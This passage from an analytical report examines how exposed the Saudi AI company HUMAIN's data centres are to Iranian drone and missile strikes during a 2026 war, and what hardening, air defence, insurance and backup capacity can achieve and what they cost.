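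HUMAIN's exposure depends on how Iran chooses its targets. If Iran looks for companies that host American military work, HUMAIN is a less obvious target than Amazon, although SpaceX, the parent of its planned customer xAI, launches satellites for the US military. If any American link is enough, HUMAIN would qualify because it runs on chips from AMD and Nvidia and plans a large AI computing site in Riyadh with Amazon. These partnerships make HUMAIN more credible to lenders, but they could also make an attack more likely.

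### The war up to December 2026

Iran and the United States agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, which Washington extended indefinitely later that month. On 17 June they signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but they soon resumed attacking each other. On 28 June they agreed to stop the attacks and resume talks, according to a US official cited in *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks* (The Straits Times, 2026). The truce collapsed on 8 July, after Iran attacked three commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

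The fighting slowed in August and picked up again in early September, around the time Amin told Semafor that HUMAIN was hardening its data centers. In October the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen allied with Iran, launched a wave of drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia. The attack matters for HUMAIN's plans at Neom because the Houthis also operate from the Red Sea coast, where Neom is located, although Neom is farther from Iran than Riyadh or Dammam.

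In November, the United States was relying mainly on a naval blockade and economic pressure. President Trump said he was keeping the war at "status quo", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw no need for major combat, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. keeping Iran war at "status quo"*. On 20 November, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, said he still hoped for a diplomatic agreement, while Trump called Iran's terms unacceptable (Al-Monitor, *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable*, 2026).

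The "status quo" still included regular attacks on the countries where AWS is trying to rebuild or keep its customers. Iran fired drones and missiles at Bahrain several times in the second half of November, including a strike on 21 November that started a fire at a civilian industrial site. Five days later in Kuwait, debris from drones shot down by air defenses killed two Italian technicians. AWS has good reason not to give a reopening date while these attacks continue.

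No public report appears to describe a hit on a data center in Saudi Arabia. But Iranian strikes damaged the oil refinery at Ras Tanura and the American embassy in Riyadh, and Saudi forces secretly struck launch sites in Iran. Ras Tanura is up the coast from Dammam, so HUMAIN's first large sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, are both in parts of the country that Iran has attacked.

The lack of reports is good evidence that no large Saudi cloud site has gone down, because banks and apps would have failed as they did in the UAE. It is weaker evidence that buildings under construction are undamaged, because they have no customers to notice an outage. Satellite companies also withheld images of parts of the region for months at the request of American officials. Pictures they released in August of one American base in Kuwait showed more than 30 damaged or destroyed structures that the public had not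 known about. Damage to an unfinished data center could have stayed hidden in the same way, though HUMAIN's contractors and lenders would probably have found out.

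## How HUMAIN says it is protecting its data centers

Amin's public account of how HUMAIN protects its data centers is only a few sentences long. He told Martin in September 2026 that, because of the war, the company was "hardening" the sites it was building. He described them as "distributed across the country" and "very well hardened in terms of security architecture". He also said "data centers are treated like critical national infrastructure", and that Saudi Arabia was applying what Aramco had learned from securing its oil facilities.

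HUMAIN published no design or budget with these statements, and no outside engineer appears to have checked the company's claims. Neither HUMAIN nor the Saudi government seems to have added any detail by early December. "Security architecture" could mean concrete walls and drone defenses, but technology companies also use the phrase for protection against hackers.

HUMAIN has a good reason to keep some of this secret, since a map of its defenses would help an attacker. But it could safely disclose how much it is spending, how long a site can run without the grid, or how quickly it expects to move customers elsewhere after an attack.

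HUMAIN says its sites are "distributed", and its locations in Riyadh, Dammam and Oxagon are far apart, but its capacity may be concentrated around Riyadh. The 2 gigawatts that Goldman Sachs is helping to finance, two-thirds of the target for 2030, would be mostly or entirely there. In October, HUMAIN also put out to tender a contract for a facility in Riyadh, which MEED calls Al-Saad. Several sites around one city are safer than a single campus, but they may still depend on the same power lines and air defenses.

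More is known about the UAE's plans, though only from anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the country would probably split its planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi into a network of sites. Officials were considering putting some sites underground and storing the most sensitive data inside mountains. The sources also mentioned interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. G42, which leads the project, said only that work was going as planned and that it kept the details under review. HUMAIN may be taking some of the same measures, but Amin didn't say which in his statements.

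### Preventing a hit and recovering from one

Some kinds of protection stop a weapon before it arrives. Others limit the damage or help the service return afterward.

| Measure | What it can do | What it can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National air defense | Stop most missiles and drones | Stop all of them, or guard every site equally well |
| Counter-drone systems at the site | Stop drones that get past the national defenses | Stop ballistic missiles |
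| Stronger structures | Contain blast, fragments and fire | Withstand a direct hit by a large missile, in most designs |
| Spare power and cooling | Keep undamaged machines running | Replace the grid for weeks |
| Distance between sites | Limit what one attack can destroy | Protect any single site |
| Copies of data elsewhere | Save the data and shorten the outage | Supply the chips to do the work |

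The best public figures on air defense come from Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*. Iran launched 5,208 drones and 2,201 ballistic missiles in the war up to 6 May, and 253 drones and 150 missiles hit something. If none of the others simply missed, defenders stopped about 95% of the drones and 93% of the missiles.

Those rates are high for a country but may not be enough to protect a single building. If Iran sent 20 drones at one data center, and each had a 5% chance of getting through independently of the others, the chance that at least one would arrive is 64%. If the site's own defenses also stopped 95% of the drones that reached them, that chance would fall to about 5%. The real improvement would be smaller, because the same tactics, such as flying very low or attacking in large numbers, can defeat both sets of defenses.

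Soliman describes this choice between giving data centers dedicated defenses and relying on the national system. He thinks defending a whole country could cost more than defending a few sites in it. But the cost of defending sites rises with their number. If capacity is spread over ten sites, a single hit does less harm, but the operator or the army needs ten sets of defenses instead of one. Soliman asks whether a 50-megawatt site deserves the same protection as a 5-gigawatt one. HUMAIN has not said how large a site would have to be to warrant that protection.

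Calling a site "critical national infrastructure," as Amin does, doesn't determine how much protection it gets, because Saudi Arabia also has to defend its oil plants, airports, cities and military bases. One analyst told Euronews (2026) that the question was how high to rank data centers among these. The analyst said the military could station interceptors beside a data center, positioned according to where it expects an attack to come from. Riyadh has to watch for attacks from at least two directions, from Iran to the northeast and from the Houthis in Yemen to the south.

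Shooting down a drone can also cause damage. Yasir Atalan's *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* reports that debris from an interception in Dubai did limited damage to an Oracle building, which may explain the unconfirmed reports of a strike on Oracle. Jamming partly avoids this problem but works poorly against drones that follow a programmed route without a radio link.

**Stronger structures.** Philip Wray, who heads property insurance at MSIG USA, told CNN that data centers are in effect giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that owners can't do much to harden them against bombs and drones (from Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026)). Burying the machines helps, but they produce so much heat that at least part of the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors.

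Wray's point applies more to direct hits than to the damage that follows them. Some of Amazon's losses came from firefighting after the drone strikes. Thick walls between halls, separate power supplies for each hall and a better way of putting out fires could have reduced that damage. HUMAIN can include these features cheaply because it has not yet built most of its data centers.

**Spare power and cooling.** A 100-megawatt data center can draw about 140 megawatts once cooling is included. Running it on diesel generators, which burn roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, would take 35,000 liters an hour, or about 25 tanker trucks a day. Those deliveries are manageable for a day or two, but they would be very hard to sustain during a long campaign against the grid, with trucks and fuel depots also at risk.

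Jesse Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, recommends power plants that serve only the data centers, stores of fuel, and physical separation from the rest of the grid. Martin reports that the Saudi energy ministry has promised HUMAIN 16 gigawatts of power. This is far more than its data centers need, but keeping them powered in an attack depends on how many separate lines and substations the power passes through, and HUMAIN has not published that number.

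**Backup capacity in other countries.** Atalan suggests that Gulf states hold backup capacity for one another, so that Saudi Arabia or Qatar could take over services if the UAE lost its data centers. He also wants them to arrange capacity outside the region, such as in India, Singapore and Turkey. Capacity outside the region is safer, since Iran has attacked several Gulf states in the same week. HUMAIN doesn't appear to have announced either arrangement.

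### Aramco and the attack on Abqaiq

Amin did not say which of Aramco's lessons he meant, but the best-known one dates from 14 September 2019, when drones and cruise missiles hit Aramco's oil processing plant at Abqaiq and its oilfield at Khurais. Marks recounts that Saudi output fell by 5.7 million barrels a day in a single morning, more than half of the country's production. The Houthis claimed responsibility, while Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, which denied it.

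Saudi air defenses failed to prevent the hit on Abqaiq. They mainly faced Yemen, and Saudi officials said the weapons had come from the north. The recovery was successful, though, and Aramco said production was back at its earlier level eleven days later. Marks credits spare capacity, experienced operators and reserves of oil. If output returned at an even pace, Aramco lost about 31 million barrels of production, but it could supply customers from storage in the meantime.

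Some of this also applies to data centers. HUMAIN can stock transformers, cooling units and switches, which otherwise take months to arrive. It can also keep repair crews on contract and connect each site to the grid by more than one route. Aramco's engineers know how to do all this, and Aramco has a reason to help because it owns part of HUMAIN.

HUMAIN can't rely on reserves as Aramco can. Computing can't be stored for use during an outage, and a bank needs its own records, whereas an oil customer doesn't care which barrel arrives. Aramco could also patch or replace damaged steel, but HUMAIN would have to buy new GPUs during a shortage, and exporters would need an American license to ship them.

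Keeping spare capacity would be the most expensive lesson to apply. Amin says that HUMAIN sells all of its capacity before it opens, so in an emergency it would have no free machines to offer a customer from a damaged site. If HUMAIN kept a fifth of its chips idle, each remaining chip would have to bring in up to 25% more to cover the same costs. With a 25% increase, compute that is 30% cheaper than a rival's would be only about 12% cheaper. HUMAIN could avoid much of this cost by selling some capacity at a discount to customers who agree to give it up in an emergency, such as developers whose model training can wait.

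Aramco also had time to repair the plant without being attacked again, but Amazon did not. Iran hit its Bahrain site with another missile on 21 July, months after the first damage there, according to Egypt Independent. A plan to recover in eleven days is of little use if another attack comes before the repairs are finished. Aramco's own plants are still vulnerable, and Iranian strikes damaged its refinery at Ras Tanura in 2026. "Like Aramco" is thus a reasonable standard for repairing damage, but it gives little assurance that damage will be prevented.

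### What protection costs

Some news and opinion articles say the war will raise the capital cost of new Gulf data centers by 15% to 20%. One of them, *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push*, an Arab News opinion piece by the consultant Lina Tayara, gives no source for the figure.

The figure seems to come from that firm, which sells market intelligence. In Enki AI's *Data Center Risk 2026*, the company's chief executive, Erhan Eren, introduces it with the words "My analysis projects" and shows no calculation. Eren sometimes describes the premium as the cost of hardening and sometimes includes insurance, which is normally a yearly expense rather than a capital cost. The articles therefore repeat one guess rather than provide several independent estimates.

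Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, expects future data centers in the region to take longer to build and cost more, but The Next Web quotes no percentage from him. Reuters could not find out how the UAE's new plans would affect costs.

If the guess were right, HUMAIN would pay $5 billion to $7 billion more for 3 gigawatts of buildings, based on Amin's figure of $11 million to $12 million per megawatt. That is a lot of money for a company still looking for most of its financing. The effect on prices would be smaller, because the building accounts for only about a quarter of the yearly cost of a data center whose operator also owns the chips. Even a 20% premium on the building would raise the total by around 5%.

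HUMAIN's recent contracts show little sign of such a premium. The Al-Saad contract works out to about $10 million per megawatt, slightly below the 2025 global average of roughly $10.7 million (PitchBook, 2026). This is weak evidence, because the contract figure is MEED's estimate and building costs differ between countries. HUMAIN may also pay for protection under separate contracts, or the Saudi military may pay for it. Still, if HUMAIN were protecting its halls with much thicker concrete, its contract prices should eventually be higher.

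### Insurance, and who bears a loss

Tayara writes that ordinary property insurance and insurance against lost business usually exclude acts of war. An operator in the Gulf therefore needs political violence insurance, which covers physical damage, lost income during a shutdown and the cost of recovery. The insurance broker Marsh now considers it essential in countries close to a conflict.

Insurance has also become harder to buy. Joe Macejak of Marsh told CNN that some insurers were not comfortable taking on certain risks, and that some clients were reconsidering their projects. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* raises the question of what war insurance would even look like for projects of this size.

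If an insurer charged a hypothetical 1% a year to cover a 100-megawatt site with a $1.15 billion building and $1.2 billion of chips, the premium would be $23.5 million a year. That is about what it would cost each year to pay off the extra construction cost if hardening made the building 20% more expensive. At 3%, the premium would be one of the site's largest expenses. Even then, insurance might be cheaper for HUMAIN than going without it, because banks generally want insurance before they lend against a building.

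Hancock (2026), in *From missiles to malware*, expects higher insurance and security spending to raise the cost of building and running Gulf data centers. She quotes Elizabeth Heyes, a researcher at the Observer Research Foundation Middle East, who asks who ultimately bears that cost. For HUMAIN there are three main candidates:

- Customers pay if HUMAIN raises its rents. A hyperscaler that installs its own GPUs in a HUMAIN building also has to insure them itself, or accept the risk.
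- HUMAIN's owners, and so mostly the state, pay if it keeps rents low.
- The Saudi government pays directly if the military defends the sites, or if the state promises to cover losses that insurers won't.

The last arrangement is probably the most likely for air defense, since private companies don't usually operate missile batteries. It would also hide part of the cost, because the government would pay for the batteries through the defense budget, using taxes and oil revenue, while HUMAIN could continue to advertise cheap compute. The government already does this for oil plants, and a ministry that depends on HUMAIN's servers may find the expense reasonable. But a comparison of prices in Riyadh and Texas would leave out the cost of missile batteries, which a data center in Texas doesn't need.

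### Can Gulf data centers be protected?

Soliman calls defending the data centers "eminently feasible," citing the interception rates. He also argues that the strikes left the Gulf's main advantages intact: patient state capital, cheap energy, and a location near customers in South Asia and East Africa. Marks, writing in the first days of the war, supports part of this argument. He considers data centers no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than the oil refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states have defended for years. Sebastian Sons, a researcher at a German think tank, told DW that data centers need the same kind of protection.

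Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Bisnow that data centers are "pretty soft targets" for a couple of cheap drones or a missile. Atalan adds that armed groups can get such drones as easily as states can, and that Amazon had designed its physical security mainly to keep out intruders. The largest data centers cover more than 7 million square feet (0.65 square kilometers), according to ORF Middle East, which doubts that anyone can easily provide constant overhead protection for such a large area.

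The attacker also has a cost advantage, since an Iranian attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars and a Patriot interceptor costs several million. Firing the interceptor still makes sense if it saves a hall with a billion dollars' worth of chips. But an attacker can make drones faster than the defender can replace interceptors, so the defender also needs guns, jammers and other cheap weapons.

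Soliman and Atalan disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both want dispersed sites, spare power and dedicated air defenses. Atalan expects delays and a wider spread of locations, but not a retreat from AI. They disagree mainly about how much protection the money will buy and whether customers will wait for it.

The comparison with refineries only partly supports Soliman. Gulf states have defended refineries for decades, and oil companies have kept investing in them. But Iran has damaged several energy plants in this war. Also, an oil company has to operate where the oil is, whereas a company that needs compute can rent it in another country, so it is likely to tolerate less risk than an oil buyer.

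His other precedents have similar limits. Taiwan built the world's leading chip industry under the threat of a Chinese invasion, but China has never bombed its factories. Ukraine is a closer match because Russia did attack its data centers, and in a later article Soliman recommends that the Gulf follow Kyiv's example, according to a summary from Libnanews (2026). But just before the invasion in February 2022, according to ORF Middle East, Ukraine's parliament lifted a ban on cloud storage for government services, which let companies such as Amazon and Microsoft move data out of the country's data centers. A Saudi ministry could also protect its data by moving it abroad, but HUMAIN earns its money by attracting computing to Saudi Arabia, so Ukraine's example offers it little help.

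Investors' decisions offer evidence for both sides. Canadian investor Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar would go ahead. Pure Data Centre Group, a London developer, paused all its Middle East investments after an Iranian missile or drone damaged one of its sites, according to Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*, which cites Ars Technica. Brookfield's partner is a state fund, while Pure appears to have been more exposed. The difference fits Soliman's view that state money will stay, but also suggests that private money may not stay without the state.

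The UAE's new plans are the most informative evidence, because its government knows better than any outside analyst what its air defenses can do. It has decided to keep building, as Soliman predicted, but it apparently no longer trusts those defenses to protect 5 gigawatts of data center capacity in one place, close to an air base that hosts American troops.

CSIS writes that Iran has attacked Saudi Arabia less fiercely than the UAE. Neither CSIS nor Atalan mentions any Saudi site in the list of 29 technology targets that Iran's Revolutionary Guards published. HUMAIN's sites may therefore have gone unharmed because Iran chose other targets, in which case the lack of damage is not evidence of how well HUMAIN has protected them.

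On 30 November the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened data centers with American links across the Middle East if the United States resumes its attacks (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He also said that Iran would not limit a new war geographically (Kommersant, 2026, *Иран пригрозил США ударами по дата-центрам в случае новой войны*). Andreas Krieg, a security researcher at King's College London, thinks the threat is partly meant to make Riyadh argue against new American strikes. He expects it to change what Gulf data centers cost and where companies build them, but not to end the plans (Wen, 2026, *伊朗警告*).
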